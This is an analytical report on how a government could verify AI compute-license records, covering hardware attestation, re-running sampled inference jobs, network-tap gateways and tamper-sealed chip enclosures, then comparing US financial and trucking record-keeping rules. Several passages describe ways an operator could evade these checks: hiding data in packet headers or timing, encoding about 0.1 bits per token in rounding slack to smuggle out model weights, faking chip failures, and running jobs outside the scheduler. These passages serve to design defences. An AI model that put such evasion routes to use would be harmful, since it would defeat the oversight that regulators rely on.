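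Frequent deposits do little good if the operator writes the entry late. The scheduler wrote the sample job record on October 19, four seconds after the job ended, so daily deposits during the previous two weeks would have contained no trace of the job. A license should require one entry when a job starts and another when it ends. Even then, a root that doesn't change overnight could mean that the accelerators were idle or that they were running an unlogged job.

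## Whether a record matches what the machines did

A Merkle proof can show that nobody has changed entry 48127 since October 19, but not that 1,024 accelerators spent the previous two weeks training a language model. To check that, an inspector needs evidence from the machines. A chip can sign a statement about its software, a trusted facility can repeat part of the job, or a device on the data center's cables can hash the traffic entering and leaving.

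### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it is running. Cloud customers already use it to check that a rented machine is genuine before they send it secret data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains most of the exchange between an accelerator and a verifier, who here would be the inspector:

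1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret into the chip and issues a certificate for the chip's identity key.
2. When the chip starts, built-in code that nobody can change loads the firmware (the chip's low-level software) and checks it. The chip then combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to produce an attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
3. The inspector collects the chip's certificates and follows the signatures up to Nvidia's root certificate. The inspector uses a separate copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the operator's copy, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate.
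4. The inspector sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 measurements, mostly hashes of firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The inspector checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

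In simplified form, the chip sends:

report = Sign(attestation key, nonce ‖ measurement 1 ‖ … ‖ measurement 64)

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a report from a day when it complied and sending it again later. But the report still covers only one moment. An operator could pass the check at 9 a.m. and load different software at 10, so a license would have to require reports at unpredictable times during a job.

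The measurements contain little information about the job being run. Nvidia's list of what its accelerators measure covers the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the chip at startup and while running, the driver's microcode and some signed proprietary data. It includes no AI model, dataset or customer. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verified result also gives the chip's model and unique identifier, the driver version and whether debugging is on. This is good evidence for an accelerator inventory, but an H100 training a forbidden model could pass exactly the same checks as one running a chatbot.

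The inspector also needs evidence from the server's main processor to connect the accelerator's report to a job. Intel's TDX technology runs a customer's software inside an encrypted virtual machine and signs a measurement of what the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a remote party can check this measurement together with the accelerator's report. If the job record included the measurement, an inspector could confirm that a particular program had started on a particular server.

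How much a launch measurement proves depends on the program being measured. An ordinary Linux system with Python installed can download and run any code after launch without changing its launch measurement. The measurement is more useful if the program can do only one fixed task, such as training the declared model and signing a hash of the training data. Customers would have to accept working inside such a program, and someone would have to review it first.

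Until recently, attestation also covered too few chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing, the mode in which accelerators hide a customer's work from the operator, did not yet support jobs on several GPUs. Newer hardware no longer has that limit. Asad and Grunseid tested eight Nvidia B200s in one server, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that works as a single protected unit. A job on 1,024 chips would still span 15 such racks, and the inspector would have to check every rack and the links between them.

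Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that the protected mode slowed inference by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with some standard settings. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other. The same slowdown would add a day and a half to two days to the invented two-week job. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, did not include the time attestation takes, and assumed that the protection works.

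Several large companies rely on attestation in their products. Google allows only attested workloads on the trusted machines behind its Private AI Compute service, which use its own TPU chips. Google Cloud says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, when it runs on Google's machines, uses Intel's and Nvidia's versions of attestation. In these products, attestation helps protect users' data from the company that runs the servers. A licensing inspector would need it to work against an operator who owns the chips and might gain a great deal by faking a report. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some of these systems. An operator has that access every day, so a license that relied on attestation would probably also need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

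An inspector who accepts an attestation report is trusting several parties:

- The accelerator's maker creates the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke.
- The main processor's maker does the same for the virtual machine.
- The factories must not have added a hidden flaw to the chips.
- Whoever reviewed the approved software must have understood what it could do.
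- The operator must not have extracted a key.

According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, a verifier can run the comparison locally instead of sending the evidence to Nvidia's cloud service. That removes one point of failure, but the reference values still come from Nvidia. Intel offers a combined check that forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service and returns no result if that service is down. A license would have to specify what an operator should do in such an outage, since a missing report could also mean that the operator was hiding something. A European government would also have to accept that its evidence depended on two American companies.

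### Re-running a sample of jobs

An inspector can check a job more directly by repeating part of it in a trusted facility and comparing the results. However, the same model often gives different outputs for the same input.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An accelerator does billions of additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling at the time. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which word a model picks, and everything after that word may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model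 received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

An inspector therefore needs a way to distinguish rounding errors from cheating. Language models produce text one token at a time. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds some random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. In Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, so they add identical noise. The inspector runs the recorded conversation through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token:

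gap = highest total − total of the token the operator reported

The gap is zero if the operator's recorded token matches the one the inspector's copy picked, which happened more than 98 percent of the time. Suppose the inspector's copy gives "river" a total of 12.31 and "stream" 12.30, but the operator recorded "stream". The gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. If the operator had recorded "bank", with a total of 9.10, the gap would be 3.21, and rounding would be unlikely to be the cause. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with what honest machines produce.

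Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. In some set-ups they made a secret change, such as substituting a compressed version of the model that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Token-DiFR detected this substitution within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

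Detecting a compressed model matters for compute accounting as well as for customers who want what they paid for, because a compressed model can run on fewer chips. An operator could claim that 1,000 accelerators had served the full model, when it had served the compressed one on 400 and used the other 600 for something it didn't log.

The results were weaker when the inspector's hardware differed from the operator's. With the largest model and mixed chip types, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a small change in randomness or a simulated bug affecting 1 percent of tokens. Other ways of combining the gaps restored much of the performance, as did using the same chips and software as the operator. A trusted facility would therefore need a few of each type of accelerator in use, and the job record should name the chip and software versions.

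Without the shared seed, an inspector can still check how likely the recorded text is under the declared model, but needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some changes. This check is also easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the randomness of a compressed model so that its text looked about as likely as the original's, the check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

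A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model from just two tokens. The operator has to compute and store these fingerprints while the model is running. This method also proves less than the first, because an operator could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and submit valid fingerprints.

Re-running takes fairly little computing because the inspector already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. Checking 1 percent of an operator's output would take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the original computing. Alternatively, the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The operator would not have to send its model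 anywhere, but these proofs are still extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that works out to about 41 days for a single 2,000-token answer.

DiFR covers inference only. For training, the usual proposal, as in Shavit's scheme, is to save copies of the model during training and repeat the steps between two of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts such methods in its "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are plausible but have no working prototype. In either case, the inspector can repeat only what the operator has declared and kept.

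### Network taps

Re-running declared jobs can't reveal undeclared ones. But an undeclared job is of little use to an operator unless its results leave the data center, normally through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and colleagues, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes all data passing between a data center and the outside world.

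The device has to satisfy both the inspector, who worries that the operator will smuggle results past it, and the operator, who worries that it will leak trade secrets to the inspector. If one chip did all the work, both would have to trust it, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can adequately prove a chip free of hidden flaws.

The design solves this with optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber and send a copy of the signal down a second fiber. A splitter runs no software that could be hacked. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. Another lets the inspector confirm that the operator's equipment hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

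The device also has to block hidden messages. Every data packet's header has a few fields the sender can fill in freely, and an operator could use them to send out a stolen or forbidden model bit by bit. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side contributes half of the randomness and commits to its half before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

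Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether it produces the same hash. The inspector learns whether the hashes match but doesn't see the content. By the same formula as for missing chips, checking 3,200 hashes gives a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that has misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

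The work each challenge requires depends on how much traffic goes into one hash. The device could produce anything from one hash per packet to one hash per month. To check a monthly hash, the facility would need to repeat a month of computing.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for 100,000 Nvidia chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte package, which is how some chatbots deliver text:

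100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes a year

The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The inspector would need another 200 petabytes to store the hashes if the device hashed every packet. These figures are deliberately high. The text alone would take about 25 petabytes at four bytes a token.

The operator can probably afford the drives, but they would hold a year of its users' conversations. Privacy advocates would object, and a leak could easily cost more than €22.5 million. An inspector who finished each month's challenges promptly could let the operator delete the content after a month or two and keep only the hashes. But the inspector could recover a single token from its hash by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet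 or hashing many packets together.

The design has large gaps, most of which Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has built the device yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits a second. Companies already sell hardware that does similar work at that speed, however. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

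The scheme also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. An extra cable, a radio transmitter or an employee with a hard drive would defeat it, so someone has to monitor the building. The scheme doesn't stop hidden jobs from running, and an operator could send out a short answer from one, such as which of two designs worked better, in a few bits. An operator with 200,000 GPUs could send out about 1,000 bits a day by pretending that some chips had failed at carefully chosen moments.

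The largest leak comes from the rounding errors that make re-running difficult. Because the facility has to tolerate small differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among the acceptable answers. With 200,000 GPUs generating text at full speed, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed, and a license could require operators to use it or similar software.

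### FlexHEG devices

The most ambitious proposal, which Petrie and colleagues call a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), is to put the inspector's equipment around the chip. A second, smaller processor would sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, where it could see all the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure would hold both processors and erase its secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The design would be open source so that governments and operators could check it for backdoors.

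*Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways for the extra processor to check a job. The simplest is much like Shavit's scheme of hashed memory snapshots. The logs could stay on site until an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or go to regulators after a delay that made any trade secrets in them less valuable.

In a more automatic version, the operator declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the extra processor recalculates a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these declarations would take about 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or about 12 terabytes over two weeks for the invented job. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to keep its own copy of the full log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device instead keep a running total of the operations of every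 accelerator that could have influenced its data. That is enough to certify that a model stayed below a FLOP limit.

FlexHEG devices could also help with missing entries, which none of the logging methods can prevent. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the devices must get permission from an outside system before they exchange data, and each request could create a log entry. An operator could still run small jobs on single chips without creating an entry, but a large training run would need thousands of chips to communicate.

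That power also draws the main political objection. A device that can withhold permission can stop a data center, which comes close to the kill switch that Nvidia campaigns against. A record duty doesn't require that power. Petrie and Aarne say that to check past work, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, and that it must disable the chip only if the government wants guarantees about future use.

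Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG devices to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, both periods would be over between 2030 and 2034. Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker, but an operator might find the added device easier to disconnect.

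### The methods compared

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Readiness in late 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip had known firmware and, with the main processor's report, the server started known software | The makers' keys and reference values are sound, and the operator hasn't extracted a key | On sale to protect customers' data; less proven against a chip's owner | Chip identities and software versions |
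| Re-running | The declared model produced the sampled outputs | The operator kept the inputs, outputs and seeds, and both sides trust the facility | Working software for inference; training needs more research | Model weights, prompts and outputs, to the facility |
| Network taps | The sampled traffic came from declared jobs | No other route leads out of the building | Design and simulation only | Hashes to the inspector, and the sampled content to the facility |
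| FlexHEG devices | How much computing a job used, and possibly what kind of job it was | The enclosure resists tampering, or at least shows it | Research stage; several years from wide use | Possibly only the certified fact; much more in the simplest version |

Suppose the operator in the invented example had trained a forbidden model and logged the job as "customer chatbot". Attestation might not reveal the lie, because the same general-purpose software can train a model and serve a chatbot. Re-running would mean that hiding the lie took a lot of computing. If 1,024 chips had served a chatbot for two weeks at 1,000 tokens a second each, they would have produced about 1.2 trillion tokens, and the inspector could ask for any of them. To fake answers that passed Token-DiFR, the operator would have to run the declared model with the declared seeds, which would take about as much computing as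 serving the chatbot honestly.

The operator could instead say that the chatbot had few users and the chips were mostly idle. Neither re-running nor a network tap would easily disprove that, but a power monitor like the one Kimpson tested might. The monitor's reference recordings have to be complete as well as honest. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

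## Prescriptive or technology-neutral rules for record integrity

A license would need a clause specifying how well operators must protect their records from alteration. The government could write it in either of two ways, both of which US financial regulators have tried. It could name a technology, which makes compliance easy to check until the technology goes out of date. Or it could state a result and let each operator choose the method, which lasts longer but may be too vague to enforce.

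### Rule 17a-4 from 1997 to 2022

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how stockbrokers keep records. In 1997 the SEC began to allow electronic storage, but only in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, known as WORM, for "write once, read many". When it amended the rule, the SEC (2022) explained that the drafters had not meant to favor any technology but had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind. A broker that wanted to use any other medium had to give 90 days' notice.

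The SEC then interpreted the wording more broadly to fit newer equipment. In 2003 it accepted other storage if hardware and software together prevented anyone from overwriting a record. In 2019 it accepted software alone, so a "non-erasable" record could be kept on an ordinary drive with only a program preventing its erasure.

Brokers complained that WORM storage was expensive and that hardly anyone used it. Their working databases changed with every trade, so they copied records into a separate WORM system, which held static snapshots that were hard to search. LPL Financial told the SEC that its WORM system served no purpose except compliance. Fidelity added that examiners usually asked for data from the working system instead. The SEC agreed, but said its staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record. However, an examiner who sees only the working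 system may never have reason to suspect an alteration.

The 2022 amendment kept WORM as an option but also lets a broker keep records in its ordinary system if that system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened, and the person responsible, if there was one. It must also contain whatever an examiner would need to recreate the original record.

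The audit trail covers only final records. A broker can change its daily list of trades throughout the day without an audit trail, because the rule requires only the finished list. A license should instead treat the entry made at the start of a job as a record in its own right, so that nobody can change it without leaving a trace while the job is running.

Neither option requires brokers to deposit evidence with an outsider, as a tamper-evident log would. A third party or a senior executive must promise in writing to give regulators the records. The promise helps if a firm refuses to hand over its records, but not if it has already edited them.

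### The commodities and drug regulators

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and swaps, once had a rule much like the SEC's. WilmerHale's *CFTC Rewrites Recordkeeping Requirements* (2017) describes the 1999 version of CFTC Rule 1.31, which listed acceptable storage, such as optical disks and CD-ROMs, and required firms to hire an outside technical consultant. In 2017 the CFTC dropped the list and the WORM and consultant requirements. Firms must now keep records "in a form and manner that ensures the authenticity and reliability" of those records, using "appropriate systems and controls".

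Firms had to work out for themselves what was appropriate. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processes most US securities trades, asked the CFTC to confirm that its storage method was acceptable. The CFTC (2017) replied that it was not endorsing any technology. It also decided not to publish technical guidelines after the only commenter on the question warned that changing standards would raise costs.

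Rule 1.31 gives firms less discretion than its main clause suggests. Its definition of a record includes electronic data "describing how and when such books and records were created, formatted, or modified", and the CFTC explained that firms must in practice keep a comprehensive audit trail. But the definition covers only data that a firm has "produced and stored". A firm whose database kept no history of edits could argue that it had nothing to preserve, though the CFTC could reply that the firm's controls weren't appropriate. The proposed definition also included data on who made a change, where relevant, but the final text omits this.

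Trade associations petitioned the SEC to adopt the CFTC's approach. The SEC refused because its own two options set "a specific and testable outcome" and the CFTC's wording does not. It also doubted that "appropriate systems and controls" would add anything to the existing duty to keep and produce records. The SEC has the better argument, because an examiner can ask a broker to restore a deleted record and see whether it succeeds, but two competent examiners could disagree about whether a firm's controls are appropriate.

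In 1997, the year of the SEC's WORM rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had adopted a rule between the prescriptive and technology-neutral approaches. Part 11 of its regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA rules, such as a drug maker's production records. It requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails", and changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". It prescribes no storage medium, so the arrival of cloud storage did not make it obsolete. The audit-trail option that the SEC introduced 25 years later closely resembles it.

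Even so, companies found Part 11 expensive. The rule let them choose their technology but did not settle how much proof they needed that their systems worked. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would interpret the rule narrowly and generally not enforce several of its requirements, including the one on audit trails, as long as companies complied with the underlying record rules.

### Messages that never reached the archive

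Storage rules cannot preserve records that firms never capture. Since December 2021, the SEC and CFTC have fined banks and brokers whose employees discussed business on encrypted messaging apps, private email and personal texts. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions since fiscal year 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties. The CFTC reported in 2024 that it had fined 22 institutions a total of $1.124 billion. The fines total about $3.4 billion, but the number of firms is less clear because some paid both agencies and the SEC counts actions.

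A firm with a flawless WORM archive could still have been fined. Internal rules did not help much either. The CFTC found that the firms generally prohibited business messages on unapproved channels, but that some of the supervisors responsible for compliance sent them too. Goldsmith Romero (2022), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Regarding Holding Wall Street Accountable* that employees had used these channels "to avoid creating records".

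The SEC has since disowned its part of the campaign, in April 2026 calling the cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" and saying that they had identified no direct harm to investors. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), from a trade association for banks and brokers, argues that the cases revealed only violations of the retention rules themselves or of other administrative rules. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an investigator would have looked for more serious violations in the missing messages. But the fines were large. The civil penalties that the SEC (2026) obtained in all its cases of fiscal year 2026 came to $343 million, about 15 percent of what it had collected in the message cases.

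Firms can't be sure which messages they have to keep. Rule 17a-4 covers communications relating to a broker's "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, that phrase dates from 1961 and the SEC has never defined it. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose two changes to its record rules in October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase. The SEC appears not to have published either proposal by early December.

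A compute license could define its duty much more precisely, because every job has to run on an accelerator and the inventory lists every accelerator, whereas employees can send a message from any phone. The license could require a record whenever anyone uses an accelerator. A job that an administrator starts directly on the machines, bypassing the scheduler, would be the equivalent of a message sent through an unapproved app.

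### Recorders in trucks

Truck regulators have the same difficulty, because a driver who has exceeded the legal limit on driving hours has a strong incentive not to record the extra hours. The European Union and the United States both require a device that automatically starts recording when the truck moves.

The European device, the tachograph, is subject to highly prescriptive rules. Before a national authority approves a model, the manufacturer must obtain separate certificates for security, function and compatibility with other equipment. Approved workshops then install, calibrate and seal each tachograph, and inspect it at least every two years. The device signs the data that inspectors download, so they can detect later changes to the file.

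In the United States, makers of electronic logging devices certify their own products by testing them against a federal specification, declaring that they comply and registering them with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Drivers and their employers may correct an entry if they explain why, but the device must keep the original, much as Part 11 requires. If the agency later decides that a device doesn't comply, it removes the device from its list, and trucking companies generally have up to 60 days to replace it. In December 2025 the agency announced that it would vet devices more thoroughly before listing them, which suggests that it had come to see self-certification as too weak.

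Self-certification would be riskier for computing than for trucking. A trucking company usually buys its logging device from another firm, which has its own reputation to protect, whereas a large operator may write its own scheduler and so vouch for itself. Full type approval would be too slow, because operators update their schedulers constantly and could hardly wait months for a certificate each time. A government could instead approve only the small program that writes and signs log entries, or the power meters used to check them, since neither should need to change often.

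### Two clauses for a compute license

The two clauses below are invented. Both begin with the same sentence about capture, because of what happened with the messaging apps. The prescriptive clause names its technology:

> The operator shall make a record at the start and end of every job, including its own jobs. It shall copy each record to WORM storage within one minute. Every hour, it shall send the Agency the signed root of a SHA-256 Merkle tree of all records.

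The neutral clause states a result:

> The operator must make a record at the start and end of every job, including its own jobs. If anyone later changes or deletes a record, the Agency must be able to detect this without relying on the operator's systems or staff. The operator must be able to produce the original record, the time of the change and the name of whoever made it.

Suppose that on November 20, 2026, an administrator changes the accelerator count in entry 48127 of last month's job records from 1,024 to 124, perhaps to bring a Chinese customer's job below the export rule's threshold.

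Under the prescriptive clause, the agency has, since October 19, held a root that covers the original entry. If the operator presents the edited entry at an inspection, it won't match that root, and the inspector can ask for the WORM copy, which still shows 1,024. However, the clause doesn't require the operator to log who edited its working database, so the inspector would know what had changed but might not know who changed it.

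The neutral clause covers the administrator who altered the records, but whether the operator complies depends on its method. An operator that sent hashes to an outside auditor and kept a separate history of edits would comply, but one that relied only on an internal audit trail would not, because the administrator might be able to edit the trail too. That operator might believe it had complied, and nobody would correct it until an inspection.

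The table compares both clauses with the existing rules, as if those rules applied to job records.

| Wording | Would an inspector detect the edit? | Would the original survive? | Would the inspector learn who made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORM (Rule 17a-4 from 1997) | Only by comparing the WORM copy with the working system | Yes, if the operator copied it before the edit | Not necessarily |
| Audit trail (Rule 17a-4 since 2022, Part 11) | Yes, unless the administrator can also edit the trail | On the same condition | On the same condition |
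| "Appropriate systems and controls" (Rule 1.31) | Depends on the controls | Probably | Perhaps |
| Prescriptive clause | Yes, from the root | Yes, in the WORM copy | Not necessarily |
| Neutral clause | Yes, if the method is sound | Yes, if the method is sound | Yes, if the operator is honest |

The last cell would change if a manager ordered the edit. The agency could still detect the edit under either clause, because it or an outside auditor would hold evidence that the manager couldn't alter. But an operator that controlled its own staff accounts could attribute the edit to anyone, so the recorded name is useful mainly against an administrator acting alone.

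An administrator who planned ahead would start the job outside the scheduler, leaving no entry to edit. That would violate both clauses, but neither would help the inspector detect it. The inspector would need compute accounting or power readings.

The prescriptive clause would also become outdated. If researchers broke SHA-256, as they broke SHA-1, operators would have to keep using it until the government amended the license. The SEC took 25 years to add an alternative to WORM. The neutral clause would let an operator switch to a new function the same week, and arguably require it to do so.

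The best arrangement is probably to make the neutral clause binding and publish the prescriptive method, with a log of edits added, as guidance. The agency would treat any operator that followed the guidance as compliant, and could update the guidance without changing the license. This would have answered the clearing corporation's question to the CFTC. Most operators would presumably adopt the published method because they would gain little by inventing another. A flaw in it could therefore affect nearly every facility at once.

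The agency could also test compliance with the technology-neutral clause directly. Once a year, without warning the staff who run the log, an inspector could have an administrator alter a dummy job record from the previous month. The operator would pass if the agency detected the change from evidence held outside the company and the operator then produced the original record, the time of the change and the administrator's name.

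## One central repository or records held by each operator

Even a perfect log covers only one operator's machines, so if a developer rents from three operators, someone has to combine their logs to see all of the work. A government could collect every operator's records in a central database or leave them with the operators and ask for them when needed, and US securities regulators have tried both approaches.

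### From blue sheets to a central database

For decades, regulators who wanted to know who had traded a stock sent brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that an electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and is still in use. Brokers keep the records and have ten business days to answer a request. Their answers cover completed trades but not canceled orders, which regulators need to detect spoofing. Spoofers place orders they don't intend to fill so that the price will move.

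On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. FINRA (2026), an industry body that oversees brokers, says the SEC could not accurately reconstruct that day's orders with the data it had. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required FINRA and the stock and options exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US stocks and listed options.

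The exchanges, FINRA and their member brokers send CAT a record each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The record gives the time, the terms of the order and identifiers. The table shows an invented order passing through two brokers.

| Event | Reporter | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|
| A customer orders 1,000 shares | Broker A | Account F-204, order A-17 |
| Broker A passes the order on | Broker A | A-17, sent as R-88 |
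| Broker B receives it | Broker B | Received as R-88, now B-52 |
| Broker B sends it to an exchange | Broker B | B-52, sent as R-91 |
| The exchange receives it | Exchange | Received as R-91, now X-33 |
| The exchange fills 600 shares | Exchange | X-33 |

Both brokers report R-88, so the database can join their records. It links the whole chain this way and gives it a single order number. Firms must report by 8 a.m. the next day and correct errors by the third day, and regulators get the linked data by the sixth.

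A regulator can then follow one order, or use a customer code to find one customer's orders at every broker. To produce the code, the broker converts the customer's Social Security number into an interim value and sends that value to CAT instead of the number. A separate part of CAT then converts the value into the final code, which brokers never see.

### Cost and results

The plan the SEC approved in 2016 called for the last brokers to start reporting by late 2019. The exchanges and FINRA declared CAT complete in July 2024, 12 years after the rule and nearly five years behind that schedule.

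| | 2016 estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first 2025 budget |

On these figures, the cost per million records was about $1.60, less than half the $3.80 that the 2016 estimates implied. Most of the overrun therefore seems to come from growth in trading, especially in options quotes, rather than from expensive processing. The SEC has since allowed CAT to process less and to delete data after three years. FINRA puts the latest 2026 budget at about $147 million.

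The plan's governance made costs harder to control. Each of the 28 exchanges and associations in the plan has one vote, and major decisions need 19 votes. Four groups of affiliated exchanges together hold 21 votes, and as few as two groups can block a decision. The members have lent CAT $915 million and recovered only a fraction of what they think brokers owe.

FINRA argues that no single market can see enough to police trading across all of them. In some cases it describes, the customer code connected accounts at different brokers that had no other apparent link in the data. In others, the code showed that suspicious-looking trades had an innocent explanation, so FINRA could close the matter without questioning any firm. These examples are relevant, but FINRA doesn't say how many there were, so it is hard to judge whether they justify the cost.

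Brokers object to the expense and the risk of a leak. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA complains of "insular decision making and significant cost overruns". But when the exchanges raised the idea of dropping the customer code to save money, industry groups opposed it because regulators would have sent them more requests instead. Compute operators might also prefer a central repository if an agency questioned them often enough.

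### Names, lawsuits and the 2026 overhaul

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in the database. The SEC exempted Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it ended the collection of customer details and let CAT delete those it already held.

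The president of the American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group, had called CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In *Davidson v. Atkins*, investors represented by the New Civil Liberties Alliance are also challenging the SEC's authority to create the database. Removing names addresses only part of their objection, because the government still collects the trades of millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

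A regulator who wants to identify a customer must now use the customer code to find the accounts and then ask each broker who owns them. The electronic blue-sheet system can't automate these requests because it doesn't use CAT's account identifiers. FINRA is considering a replacement that would use them, and wants it to run alongside CAT so that customer names stay separate from trade records.

In the court case that has changed most so far, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down CAT's funding model in July 2025. According to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost to brokers. The ruling left the database in place, and CAT ran on its reserves for a time. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary model that splits the cost of each trade evenly among the exchange or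 FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The model expires in March 2028, and the American Securities Association and others have challenged it in the same court.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over CAT, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC. Firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and comments are open until January 25, 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). SIFMA (Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)) and the American Securities Association support the plan. FINRA recommended something similar in June, partly on the grounds that the SEC decides what CAT must do and would think harder about the expense if it had to pay. The same argument would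 apply to a licensing agency that could demand any record at the operators' expense.

### When computing crosses between firms

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is useful mainly because one order can pass through several firms, and one trader can use many brokers. Most computing jobs, however, stay with one operator because training needs tightly connected chips.

Resellers are the closest parallel to brokers. If an operator rents 4,000 accelerators to a reseller, which rents them to a developer, the operator's log contains only the reseller's name. But the operator and the reseller could both put their contract number in their job records, much as both brokers report R-88. This would work only if the license or a separate law also required resellers to keep records.

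A developer that splits a training run among operators is harder to trace. It can train for a month with one operator, save the model, copy it to the next operator and continue. The saved state of a model with 300 billion parameters takes up roughly 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in a little over an hour. The operators never deal with each other, so their records have no shared number like R-88. A hash of the saved model could serve as one, but the developer could keep the hashes from matching by changing a single parameter before loading the file.

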